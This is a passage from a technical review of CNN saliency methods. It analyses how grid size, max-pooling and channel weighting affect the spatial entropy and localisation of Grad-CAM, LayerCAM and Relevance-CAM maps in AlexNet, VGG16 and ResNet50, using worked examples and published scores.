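VGG16 shows a second, smaller sign of learning. Between conv13 and conv14, the trained entropy falls from 0.4213 to 0.3868, while the untrained entropy rises from 0.4035 to 0.4288. If both rows belong to the last stage, their grids are the same size and downsampling can't be the cause. In AlexNet, from the third convolution to the last ReLU, all on a 13×13 grid, the trained entropy also falls, from 0.442 to 0.393, while the untrained entropy rises slightly. The kangaroo tests show the same falls in both networks,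 with and without fine-tuning. So training probably does smooth the maps a little near the end of a network, lowering entropy by about 0.03 to 0.06, a small part of the total fall.

Partly successful networks would have been a useful intermediate case. Muşat and Andonie trained all three networks from scratch on Caltech101, where VGG16 reached 62% accuracy and ResNet50 only 43%, compared with 87% and 93% after fine-tuning. They report no entropies for the networks trained from scratch, so we don't know whether smoother late maps go with better classification. When a reviewer asked them to connect the two more closely, they replied that classification performance is independent of spatial entropy.

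### Layers on grids of the same size

If grid size matters most, layers with equally large grids should have similar entropies in every network. The published values allow a rough check. AlexNet's grids are 55, 27, 13 and 6 cells wide, close to those of the other two networks. The VGG16 entries rest on the assumption that conv1 to conv13 are its convolutions in order, though the odd label "conv14" makes this somewhat doubtful. Each table entry gives the trained value first and the untrained value second.

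| Native grid | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112×112 | (none) | conv3: 0.80, 0.73 | conv1: 0.79, 0.66 |
| 55×55 or 56×56 | conv1: 0.68, 0.68 | conv5: 0.67, 0.63 | block1: 0.68, 0.51 |
| 27×27 or 28×28 | maxpool1: 0.53, 0.51 | conv10: 0.55, 0.52 | block2: 0.59, 0.42 |
| 13×13 or 14×14 | relu5: 0.39, 0.39 | conv13: 0.42, 0.40 | block3: 0.46, 0.34 |
| 6×6 or 7×7 | maxpool3: 0.31, 0.30 | maxpool5: 0.31, 0.34 | block4: 0.28, 0.30 |

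The trained values agree surprisingly closely. On the grids about 56 cells wide, they differ by only 0.01, although AlexNet's layer is its first convolution and ResNet50's block1 ends with its tenth. Grid width therefore predicts a trained map's entropy much better than the number of preceding layers does. The agreement is not perfect, since VGG16's conv12, which should also have a 14×14 grid, scores 0.51.

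The untrained values agree less well, because the untrained ResNet50 has much smoother maps than the other two until the last grid. So grid size isn't the only way the architecture affects the maps. One possible reason is that each random convolution mixes neighbouring values and blurs the picture slightly. On grids of 56×56 and smaller, ResNet50 has more convolutions than the other two networks, so it would blur the most, and training would have to undo the blurring. This is a guess, and the small network described next gives it little support.

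### A network without downsampling

AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 all shrink their grids, so Muşat and Andonie also built a network that doesn't. They started from LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, and removed all its downsampling. The resulting network has four 3×3 convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, and three fully connected layers. Its grid stays at 32×32 throughout on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10. After 20 epochs of training, it classified about 72% of the test images correctly.

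| Convolution | Trained, before ReLU | Trained, after ReLU | Untrained, before ReLU | Untrained, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4273 | 0.4454 | 0.5948 | 0.6062 |
| 2 | 0.4505 | 0.5025 | 0.5802 | 0.6189 |
| 3 | 0.4354 | 0.4661 | 0.6101 | 0.6123 |
| 4 | 0.4187 | 0.4415 | 0.5674 | 0.5798 |

From the first convolution to the last ReLU, entropy rose by 3% in the trained network and fell by 3% in the untrained one. Every ReLU raised the entropy, by as much as 0.05 in the trained network, and the third and fourth convolutions lowered it again. Neither network showed the steady decline seen in the three larger networks. Without downsampling, neither training nor four convolutions made the maps noticeably smoother with depth.

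This is good evidence that the shrinking grid causes the decline, but the network is very small. Its last convolution has a receptive field of only 9×9 pixels, compared with 196×196 in VGG16's, so it can't respond to a whole object as VGG16's late layers can. A deeper network might develop smoother late maps without any downsampling. Testing this would require training a network like VGG16 on a full-sized grid, which would take a lot of memory.

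In this network, training lowered the entropy by 0.12 to 0.17 at every layer, whereas in VGG16 and ResNet50 it raised the entropy of the early layers. Muşat and Andonie note that the untrained values are much larger but don't explain why. These results don't support a general rule about whether training makes a layer's maps rougher or smoother.

This network also cannot separate two possible causes. Its grid is as large as the image, so its maps never need enlarging. Removing the downsampling therefore removed both any effect of pooling on a map's content and any effect of enlarging a coarse map on its score.

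### How pure noise would score

Muşat and Andonie themselves give an example in which entropy changes with resolution alone, without any learning. Under a magnifying glass, a newspaper photograph consists of black and white patches, and the entropy of its grey levels is low. At reading distance, many greys appear and the entropy rises. From far away, the picture blends into a uniform grey and the entropy approaches zero.

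Something similar could happen to a saliency map when its grid shrinks. The calculation below, done for this report, shows the size of the effect for pure noise.

Suppose a 7×7 map, whose 49 cells have random grey levels, all different, is enlarged to 224×224 by copying each cell into a 32×32 square. Each row of the enlarged map has 223 pairs of horizontal neighbours, and only six of them (2.7%) cross the border between two cells. In all the others, both pixels have the same value. The entropy of single pixels, H(0), is log₂ 49 = 5.61 bits, and the entropy of a pair is 5.79 bits. The relative entropy is therefore (5.79 − 5.61)/5.61, or about 0.03. Vertical pairs give the same result.

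The table repeats the calculation for larger grids. The last column covers the other possibility, scoring the noise on its native grid without enlarging it. From 28×28 upwards, the calculation assumes that all 256 grey levels are equally common.

| Native grid of the noise | Pairs that cross a cell border after enlargement | Spatial entropy, enlarged | Spatial entropy, native grid |
|---|---|---|---|
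| 7×7 | 2.7% | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| 14×14 | 5.8% | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 28×28 | 12% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 56×56 | 25% | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 112×112 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 224×224 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The score falls from 0.87 to about zero, even though the content is equally random in every row. On the native grids, it falls because there are too few pairs. This limits the pair entropy of a 7×7 map to 5.4 bits, which is less than H(0) and makes the score slightly negative. Even the 224×224 noise doesn't reach 1, because its 49,952 horizontal pairs are too few to cover the 65,536 possible combinations of grey levels evenly.

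These figures aren't comparable with the published entropies, because heatmaps aren't noise and software usually enlarges them by interpolation. Interpolation creates intermediate grey levels, so it gives different scores from copying. The calculation shows only that a shrinking grid can greatly lower spatial entropy without any change in content, whichever way one scores the maps.

Muşat and Andonie don't say whether they calculated entropy before or after enlarging the heatmaps. They started from Utku Ozbulak's public Grad-CAM code. The documentation for a copy of that code, Ecosyste.ms' *Convolutional Neural Network Visualizations*, shows heatmaps on top of the original photographs, so the code must enlarge them at some point. The documentation doesn't describe that step, and it couldn't show when entropy was calculated anyway, because Muşat and Andonie added that calculation themselves.

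The random-weight control can't answer the question either. An untrained network has the same coarse late grids as a trained one, so its scores include the effects of both the network's operations and measuring a coarse map. A simple way to separate these effects would be to shuffle the cells of each map on its native grid and score the shuffled map the same way. Shuffling keeps the grid and the grey levels but destroys the arrangement. If the original scored well below its shuffled version, the smoothness would be a real property of the map.

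### Entropy within one layer during training

The 2022 follow-up avoids the problem of grid size by tracking each layer during training. A layer's grid stays the same throughout, so any change in its entropy must come from the weights. Muşat and Andonie found that the entropy of most VGG16 layers rose in the first epochs on CIFAR-10 and then levelled off, and they report the same pattern for ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet. This fits the higher early values of the trained networks in the 2020 tables.

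They also compared the layers on either side of four of VGG16's five pooling layers. The entropy dropped across each pooling layer. During training, the entropy of the layer after the pooling rose to roughly the untrained level of the layer before it. The 2020 values for ResNet50 loosely follow this pattern. The trained block1 scores 0.68 against 0.66 for the untrained conv1, and the trained block3 scores 0.46 against 0.42 for the untrained block2. The trained block4 is an exception, scoring 0.28 against 0.34 for the untrained block3.

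A few layers behaved differently, and Muşat and Andonie give layer 28 as an example. They number the layers from 0 and count ReLUs and pooling layers, so in PyTorch's standard VGG16 layer 28 is the last convolution, the usual choice for Grad-CAM. They had no good explanation for the exceptions and suggested that such layers might be redundant. The size of the grid may also have contributed, because this layer's grid has only four cells for CIFAR-10 images.

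The follow-up tested the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network first fits its training data and later compresses its internal representation, discarding details of the input that it doesn't need. Muşat and Andonie first looked for these two phases in the mutual information between maps, which measures how much one map reveals about another. It rose for a few epochs and then followed no clear pattern, so they concluded that the theory does not apply there. They then interpreted the rise in spatial entropy as fitting and the plateau as compression, even though entropy does not fall during a plateau.

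Andonie and Muşat are less careful in their 2024 synthesis about how each layer's entropy changes during training. In one passage they say it rises to a peak and then declines, and in another that it rises and then plateaus. The second description matches the 2022 results.

Muşat and Andonie also used the plateau to decide when a layer could stop learning. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and froze a layer's weights once the entropy of its maps had barely changed over five epochs. After 60 epochs they had frozen six convolutional layers, and the best accuracy by then was 87.45%, the same as with normal training. The method took 133 minutes instead of 72 because of the time spent computing entropies. The result suggests that those six layers had little left to learn. It doesn't show that entropy is a good way to find such layers, since they didn't compare the method with freezing six other layers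 or freezing layers on a fixed schedule.

### Removing convolutions but keeping the pooling layers

The layer-removal experiment also bears on the question, though not for the reason Muşat and Andonie had in mind. The network with eight of VGG16's convolutions removed was almost as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the full one, and it still had all five max-pooling layers. It had two convolutions in the first stage, one in each of the next three and none in the last.

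If the number of convolutions made the late maps smooth, the smaller network should have had rougher ones. Muşat and Andonie compared maps of a photograph of a truck after each removal and found that their overall structure stayed the same. When a reviewer asked about an unusually bright patch in one of the last-layer maps, they answered that the map's spatial entropy was similar to that of the other versions at the same depth. This is what one would expect if the pooling layers set the smoothness of the final map, but the comparison uses only one photograph, and they give no figures for it.

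The experiment's other results concern efficiency more than saliency maps. After four removals, the network had 9.3 million weights and an accuracy of 89.57%. VGG11, a smaller standard version of VGG with 9.8 million weights, reached 87.83%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network with eight convolutions removed was slightly more accurate than the full one (63.78% versus 62.61%). A reviewer asked whether accuracy would also drop sharply at the ninth removal if different layers were removed. Muşat and Andonie left that to future work and described entropy as a heuristic for choosing layers.

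In 2024, Andonie and Muşat attributed the decline in AlexNet's entropy to "repeated downsampling". This explanation applies equally to trained and untrained AlexNet.

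## Why Grad-CAM loses the object in early layers, and what later methods recover

Grad-CAM maps from early layers are rougher than those from late layers, and they mostly miss the object. This is partly a limitation of Grad-CAM, since other methods locate the object much better from the same early activations, especially in ResNet50. It is less clear whether early layers can distinguish one class of object from another.

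### The first layer sweeps

In the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for "tiger cat" at a series of convolutional layers in AlexNet and VGG16. The deepest convolutional layer gave the best-looking maps, and localisation got steadily worse in shallower layers. They attributed this to receptive fields, since units in a shallow layer take input from only small patches of the image and can respond to local features but not to a whole cat.

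In ResNets, Grad-CAM maps got worse in steps towards the earlier layers. Selvaraju and colleagues ran the sweep on a 200-layer ResNet, with a cat and a dog as the targets. The maps highlighted the right animal at the last convolution and throughout the last group of residual blocks, but failed in earlier groups, which have larger grids. In a question-answering system built on a 200-layer ResNet, most neighbouring layers gave similar maps, and the maps differed more where the output dimensions changed. They write that ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behave similarly, but they show only the 200-layer sweep.

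This evidence consists only of pictures of a few examples, with no scores. Later papers measured the same decline using intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and the object share divided by the area that either covers. IoU ranges from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match.

*Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM maps from VGG16 with hand-drawn object outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012. The average IoU from the first stage to the fifth was 10.1%, 10.9%, 11.7%, 14.0% and 25.3%. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested ResNet50 using bounding boxes on 2000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Grad-CAM scored 12%, 18%, 22% and 34% from block1 to block4. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because outlines and boxes cover different areas. But the largest gain in both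 networks comes at the last stage, and VGG16 gains very little before it.

### What one weight per channel throws away

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which scales the channel's whole activation pattern before it is added to the map. This works badly for a channel that responds to both the object and the background, because the weight scales both responses equally.

Suppose a cat sits in front of a fence. The table compares an early channel that detects vertical edges with a late channel that responds only to cats. For simplicity, both have the same gradients.

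| | Cat's ear | Cat's back | Fence | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the "cat" score | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Edge channel, activation | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Edge channel, Grad-CAM | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cat channel, activation | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat channel, Grad-CAM | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients correctly show that a stronger edge at the ear would raise the cat score and a stronger edge at the fence would lower it. But Grad-CAM multiplies the whole edge channel by their average, 0.5, which makes the fence as bright as the ear. If the gradient at the fence were −5, the average would be −0.5, and the channel would contribute negatively to the cat map even at the ear. The cat channel avoids this problem because its activation is zero at the fence.

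For the same reason, the exact weighting matters little at the end of a network. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the average gradient with the maximum, the error rate for drawing boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs rose only from 59.65% to 59.96%.

A real layer has many channels, and with the right weights, others could cancel out the fence. So the example shows how averaging can fail, but not how much of the measured loss averaging causes.

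### Why ResNet50's last block is a special case

As explained earlier, averaging the gradient loses nothing at the output of ResNet50's last residual block, and Grad-CAM matches the older method CAM there. The proof is short. If wₖ is the linear layer's weight for channel k, b is a constant and Z is the number of cells, the class score is

y = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

Increasing one activation by a small amount raises the score by wₖ/Z times that amount, so

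∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j) = wₖ/Z

The right-hand side doesn't contain i or j, so the gradient is wₖ/49 in every cell, and so is its average. CAM uses wₖ, so the two methods' weighted sums differ only by a factor of 49, which disappears when software rescales the map for display.

The proof covers only that one output. Any earlier layer has further convolutions between it and the pooling, and those can treat positions differently.

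VGG16 has no global average pooling layer, and its first fully connected layer has separate weights for all 7×7×512 = 25,088 values it receives. A channel that detects ears can therefore matter more at the top of the picture than at the bottom. Max-pooling makes the gradients even more uneven because it passes them back to only one cell in each window. To use CAM on VGG16, researchers have to replace the fully connected layers and retrain the network, which raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4% in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues.

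### LayerCAM weights each position separately

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, proposed a method in 2021 that is meant to give reliable maps at any depth. Its formula weights each activation by its own positive gradient:

L(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)) · Aₖ(i,j) )

In the fence example, the edge channel now gives 3×4 = 12 at the ear and 0 everywhere else.

Because LayerCAM drops negative gradients, its map for one class can highlight an object of another class. This is easiest to see at ResNet50's last block, where the gradients don't vary by position, so LayerCAM differs from Grad-CAM only in ignoring the channels that count against the class. Suppose a "fur" channel has a weight of 1 for "cat" and a "dog face" channel has a weight of −2. On a dog, their activations are 3 and 2. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is 3 − 4 = −1, which it clips to 0, so its cat map doesn't highlight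 the dog. LayerCAM counts only the fur channel and gets 3, so its cat map highlights the dog.

A test on a different network suggests this matters in practice. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) trained EfficientNet-B1, a newer convolutional network, to recognise brain tumours, then replaced its final classifier with random weights. On 60 scans, the LayerCAM maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM. This is probably because about half of random weights are positive, so LayerCAM still adds up a large share of whatever is active. The test used LayerCAM only on the deepest layer, so it doesn't measure how class-sensitive the method is in early layers.

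*Region-CAM* (2025) reports that its method scores 51.7% on an ImageNet test that requires both the right class and an accurate bounding box. This is 4.5 points higher than LayerCAM, which puts LayerCAM at about 47%.

### What early stages add in VGG16

Dong and colleagues provide better evidence about depth, because they scored several methods on VGG16 with and without the early stages. They combined stages by enlarging the five maps and adding them. They also tried a version of Grad-CAM that sets negative gradients to zero before averaging. It still has one weight per channel, so its design falls between Grad-CAM and LayerCAM. The scores are average IoU on PASCAL VOC 2012.

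| Method | Last stage only | All five stages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 25.31% | 21.57% | −3.74 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 26.23% | 26.87% | +0.64 |
| LayerCAM | 26.14% | 30.83% | +4.69 |

The three methods perform almost equally on the last stage, so nearly all of the difference comes from how they handle the other four. With ordinary Grad-CAM, including the early stages makes the results worse. Removing negative gradients gains less than a point at the last stage but more than five points when all the stages are included. Weighting each position separately gains another four. These gains are consistent with positive and negative gradients in early channels canceling out when averaged, as in the fence example.

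Dong and colleagues also discarded the smallest fifth of the positive gradients, which raised the five-stage Grad-CAM score to 28.34%. They conclude that shallow maps hold useful detail about the object, obscured by noise. They call this detail "non-discriminative", meaning it doesn't separate one class from another.

Positional weights do better than channel weights on some sets of images, but not on all. On KSDD2, a set of photographs of factory surfaces with small defects, five-stage LayerCAM scored 28.9%, and five-stage Grad-CAM with positive gradients scored 33.0%.

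Dong and colleagues also didn't score the early stages on their own after removing the noise. Their results would look much the same if those stages only sharpened the outline of an object that the last stage had already found.

### Relevance-CAM chooses better channel weights

Lee and colleagues scored maps from single early layers of ResNet50. Their method, Relevance-CAM, still gives each channel one weight but doesn't use gradients to calculate it. They argue that gradients get noisier as they pass back through more layers, a problem known as shattered gradients.

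Relevance-CAM uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and works backwards, dividing it among the units of each layer in turn. Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. To make the result depend more on the class, the method also spreads the negative of the class score evenly over all the other classes before propagating. The weight of a channel is the sum of its relevance over all positions.

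The table gives the IoU with ImageNet bounding boxes. Score-CAM, another method that doesn't use gradients, masks the image with each channel's activation pattern and weights the channel by the resulting change in the class score.

| Method | block1 | block2 | block3 | block4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 12% | 18% | 22% | 34% |
| Score-CAM | 21% | 25% | 28% | 34% |
| Relevance-CAM | 30% | 32% | 32% | 34% |

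All three methods add up the same activations with one weight per channel, and only the weights differ. At block1, better weights raise the score from 12% to 30%, almost the level of the last block. So the loss of position can't fully explain Grad-CAM's failure. Some early channels evidently follow the object fairly well, and Grad-CAM gives them the wrong weights.

In one photograph of a tench (a freshwater fish), Grad-CAM's weights at block3 were noisy and nearly uniform across channels, and even its most heavily weighted channel did not highlight the fish. The three channels that Relevance-CAM weighted most heavily all did.

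Lee and colleagues don't report a baseline for their IoU scores. A map that marked the whole image would score the fraction of the image that the box fills, which can be large in ImageNet photographs, so 30% may be less impressive than it looks. The gap between 12% and 30% on the same images is still informative.

For VGG16 they report a different measure, average drop, where lower is better. They keep only the half of the pixels with the highest saliency, run the image through the network again and record the percentage drop in the class's probability.

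| Method | ResNet50, block2 | ResNet50, block4 | VGG16, third pooling layer | VGG16, fifth pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 23.1% | 85.4% | 23.2% |
| Score-CAM | 56.6% | 21.9% | 76.1% | 21.2% |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.0% | 21.5% | 72.3% | 22.4% |

Relevance-CAM recovers much of the loss in ResNet50 but little in VGG16. Lee and colleagues conclude that ResNet50's intermediate layers can extract features specific to a class and that VGG16's mostly can't. Both early layers have a 28×28 grid, so resolution doesn't explain the difference. But 22 convolutions lead up to the end of block2 in ResNet50 and only seven to the third pooling layer in VGG16, so ResNet50 has had many more steps in which to build complex features. The comparison can't separate the effect of those extra steps from that of the shortcuts. (The VGG16 in this test also has batch normalisation, which the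 original lacks.)

Average drop is a questionable measure too. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left it out of their tests because other researchers had found a flaw in it. It may also penalise fine-grained maps, since using a speckled map to choose which half of an image's pixels to keep produces a speckled image, unlike anything in the training set.

### Combining layers in newer methods

Researchers keep returning to early layers because late maps are coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which Grad-CAM fails to highlight some bicycles, and suggest that the bicycles' frames are too thin for a 14×14 grid. Several newer methods try to combine the detail of early maps with the reliability of late ones.

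*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer. Each layer gets an importance score, the mean or maximum of its channel weights, and the method drops layers whose score isn't positive. It then caps the highest scores at a percentile p that the user chooses, so that a few layers can't dominate. A lower p gives early layers more influence relative to late ones.

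Wall and colleagues tested six networks, including VGG16 and ResNet50, on 928 PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs that each contain one class. Their main result is for DenseNet121, another convolutional network, where IoU rose from 39.0% with Grad-CAM to 46.8%. But for each photograph they tried eleven values of p and kept the one with the highest IoU, which requires knowing where the object is, while they scored only one Grad-CAM map. The gain of 7.8 points is therefore an upper limit on what a user could expect. They acknowledge this by describing the result as the method's performance when optimally tuned. With p fixed for all images, even the worst setting beat FullGrad, an older method that also uses every layer. They also report that including earlier layers improved localisation.

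*Combi-CAM* (Faget, Lisani and Colom, 2026) simply adds the Grad-CAM maps from the 32 blocks of an EfficientNet-B4 that predicts where a photograph was taken, without weighting the layers. The paper gives example images but no localisation scores. In an aerial view of Paris, the maps highlighted the Eiffel Tower only from block 22 onwards, with the highest values in blocks 22 to 29. The last block's map was weaker and more diffuse.

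Everything that blocks 22 to 29 detect has to pass through later layers to reach the output, so Faget and colleagues aren't justified in inferring that these blocks contribute more to the decision than the last block does. Still, their example usefully contrasts with the sweeps by Selvaraju and colleagues, because its clearest map comes from well before the end of the network. The task may explain the difference. Guessing a location depends on the whole scene, and a broad final map could accurately reflect that.

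Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ask when an earlier layer is needed at all. If an object fills a share ρ of the image, it covers about

n = ρ · H · W

cells of a layer whose grid has H rows and W columns. The brightest point of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell. An object narrower than a cell can fall between two centres, and then no choice of weights will put the brightest point on it. An object two cells wide and two cells high always contains a centre, wherever it lies. They therefore recommend adding a finer layer when an object covers fewer than about four cells.

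Four cells cover 8.2% of the image on ResNet50's final 7×7 grid (a square 64 pixels wide) and 2.0% on the 14×14 grid of VGG16's last convolution (a square 32 pixels wide). By this rule, VGG16's usual map can handle objects with a quarter of the area.

Like LayerCAM, SVD-Fusion CAM gives each position its own weight, but it first reduces the gradients to the few strongest patterns that the channels share. In the paper that introduced it, it was compared with a related method that has one weight per channel, using 859 brain scans with EfficientNet-B1 and 1401 PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs with EfficientNet-B0. Both methods were scored by pointing-game accuracy.

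| Weighting | Brain scans, deepest layer | Brain scans, finer layer added | VOC, deepest layer | VOC, finer layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per channel | 20.5% | 18.7% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Separate weights by position | 25.8% | 43.3% | 91.2% | 94.7% |

The finer layer helped a lot only when the target was small and the method used positional weights. On average, the tumours fill about 3% of the scan, and the VOC objects fill 44% of the photograph. Among the VOC photographs, the finer layer gained 21.4 points for objects under 5% of the image and 1.0 point for those over 35%. The need for positional weights matches what Dong and colleagues found in VGG16, where the early stages lowered the score with plain Grad-CAM and raised it with LayerCAM.

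The finer layer also slightly reduced the share of the map's total score that fell inside the object's box across all the VOC photographs, but it raised that share for small objects. The effect switched from a rise to a fall at an object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four.

The number of cells an object covers limits what a map can resolve, but the map also depends on the evidence the network uses. Glioma and meningioma tumours cover an average of 2.5 and 3.0 cells of the deepest layer, respectively, but with the finer layer added, the maps pointed to 24% of the gliomas and 75% of the meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by swelling in the surrounding tissue, outside the area marked as tumour. If so, a map that correctly shows the network's evidence would still count as a miss.

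### Is the information missing, or does Grad-CAM miss it?

Early layers must already contain, in some form, the class information that late layers use, because a network computes its late layers entirely from its early ones. Grad-CAM takes a weighted sum of a layer's channels, so whether it can show the object in an early layer depends on how well individual channels line up with the object.

In ResNet50, early-layer activations do contain useful information, at least for finding an object. At block1, Relevance-CAM reaches 30% and Grad-CAM 12% using the same activations, so most of Grad-CAM's loss there comes from failing to extract that information.

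Showing that a map distinguishes classes is harder, because many ImageNet photographs have only one prominent object, and a map can score well by marking that object whatever the target class. In Lee and colleagues' example, Relevance-CAM separates a zebra from an elephant in the same picture, even at block1. They argue that relevance propagation sets only the channel weights and can't change where a channel responds, so some early channels must respond to one animal and not the other. The argument is sound, but a channel that detects stripes would be enough. The later layers link stripes to "zebra", and the backward pass turns that link into a high weight for the channel.

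Their photograph of a magpie on a rod also fits this explanation. Maps from block3 and block4 highlight only the bird. The rod starts to appear at block2, and at block1 the map covers both. Lee and colleagues suggest that the early layer treats bird and perch as one class because magpies in ImageNet often sit on branches. It is at least as likely that block1 has no channel that responds to a magpie's outline but not to a rod's.

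The case that early layers lack class features is stronger in VGG16. At its third pooling layer, even Relevance-CAM's maps lose 72% of the class probability, and the gains from combining stages could come from sharper outlines alone. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) still describes shallow maps in general as "often noisy and less class-discriminative", and its method uses deep layers to identify which parts of a shallow map are reliable.

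## What max-pooling, strided convolution and residual connections do to a map

Downsampling causes part of the noise in early-layer maps. As gradients travel back from the class score towards the image, max-pooling and strided convolution pass very unequal gradients to neighbouring cells. This unevenness shows up in methods that weight each position separately, such as LayerCAM, while Grad-CAM removes most of it by averaging the gradients across positions. Residual connections carry gradients back through a block largely intact, which should make maps from the same stage look alike.

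### Max-pooling sends the gradient to one cell

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so a slight change to any other value has no effect on the output. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives the derivative as 1 for the chosen value and 0 for the rest. If a 2×2 window holds the values 3, 1, 0 and 2, and the gradient at the pooled output is 0.8, the 3 receives a gradient of 0.8 and the other values receive 0.

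| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient after max-pooling | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient if shared equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Activation × shared gradient | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

In LayerCAM, only the top left cell is highlighted, although the bottom right is nearly as active. If this window were the whole channel, Grad-CAM's average gradient would be 0.2 regardless of how the 0.8 was split among the cells. Its map would then have the values in the last row.

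### Grad-CAM on either side of a pooling layer

It follows that Grad-CAM uses essentially the same channel weights just before and just after VGG16's last pooling layer. Write Aₖ for the 14×14 activations that enter the layer and Bₖ for the 7×7 activations that leave it. Each value of Bₖ passes its whole gradient to one cell of Aₖ, so the sums are equal:

Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j) = Σᵤᵥ ∂y/∂Bₖ(u,v)

Grad-CAM divides the left side by 196 cells and the right side by 49, so

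αₖ(before) = ¼ αₖ(after)

The factor of four is the same for every channel and disappears when software rescales the map for display. The two maps therefore differ only because one sums the original activations and the other sums the pooled ones.

That difference can still matter, because each channel picks its own maximum. Suppose a second channel has the values 0, 2, 1 and 0 in the same window, and both channels have a weight of 1. Before pooling, the weighted sums are 3, 3, 1 and 2. After pooling, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5, which is higher than in any of the four cells. If the second channel's weight is −1 instead, the sums before pooling are 3, −1, −1 and 2, and the pooled sum is only 1. Pooling can therefore brighten a window when supporting channels peak at different cells, and dim it when supporting and opposing channels do.

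The weights match only if Aₖ is the output of the ReLU, which is the pooling layer's input. A map taken before the ReLU can have different weights, because the ReLU blocks the gradient in any pooling window without a positive value.

The same reasoning applies to AlexNet, although its pooling windows overlap and the factor isn't exactly four. The entropy drops that Muşat and Andonie measured at AlexNet's pooling layers must therefore come from the pooled activations and the smaller grid, not from a change in the channel weights.

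### Sharing the gradient equally

Han, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *CG-fusion CAM*, traced scattered LayerCAM maps to max-pooling. They had trained VGG16 to recognise laser damage on the optics of a fusion facility, and its LayerCAM maps often showed one damaged spot as several. They found the same scattering in the gradients of single channels.

Their fix changes only the gradients used for the map, not the network's predictions. It divides the gradient equally among the cells in each pooling window, as in the last two rows of the table above. This would not help Grad-CAM, because its channel averages would stay the same.

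The table gives their results on 338 images with hand-labelled damage. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are damaged, and recall is the share of damaged pixels that the method highlights. False detections are highlighted regions that don't correspond to any damage.

| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 7.1% | 7.1% | 98.0% | 5.5% |
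| LayerCAM | 41.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 19.6% |
| Equal shares | 52.2% | 75.5% | 94.9% | 8.7% |
| Equal shares and fusion | 63.8% | 84.2% | 93.6% | 0.9% |

Sharing the gradient equally raised IoU by 10.4 points and more than halved the false detections. The further gain from fusion says less about saliency maps, because the fusion step adds the brightness of the original photograph to the map. This works well here because damage appears as bright spots on a dark background. (Two networks trained on pixel-level labels scored 63.9% and 68.3%.)

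A map that outlines the damage better may still be less faithful to the network. In the example window, slightly raising the 2 would not change the class score, so its true gradient is zero. But raising it by more than 1 would make it the new maximum, so giving it a share of the gradient has some justification.

### Pooling noise without training

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns from coarse to fine, to measure how much fine-grained variation the gradients contain at each layer of VGG16 and ResNet50V2. ResNet50V2 is a version of ResNet50 with a different order of operations inside each residual block.

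In VGG16, fine patterns got stronger each time the gradient passed back through a max-pooling layer, and weaker as it passed through the convolutions of the next stage. An untrained VGG16 showed a similar pattern of increases and decreases, with slightly more fine variation overall, so the noise comes mainly from the architecture. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling, which gives each cell an equal share of the gradient, made these increases smaller.

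The noise also depends on downsampling. When Muzellec and colleagues moved VGG16's pooling window one cell at a time instead of two, each pooling layer added less high-frequency variation. Moving it four cells at a time instead of two made little difference.

Nie and colleagues appear to disagree. They found that adding a max-pooling layer to a small network with random weights did not visibly change its gradient map. But that map already looked like random noise, so it had little room to get worse.

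Much of the fine variation in pixel-level maps seems to be uninformative. Muzellec and colleagues filtered it out of ResNet50's gradients and scored the maps by insertion and deletion. Insertion adds pixels to a blank or blurred image, starting with the most salient, and tracks the rise in class probability. Deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order. A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so the overall score is insertion minus deletion. Filtering raised this score for plain gradient maps from 0.18 to 0.28. They chose the filter strength that maximised the score on a separate set of images.

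### Strided convolution reads some cells more often

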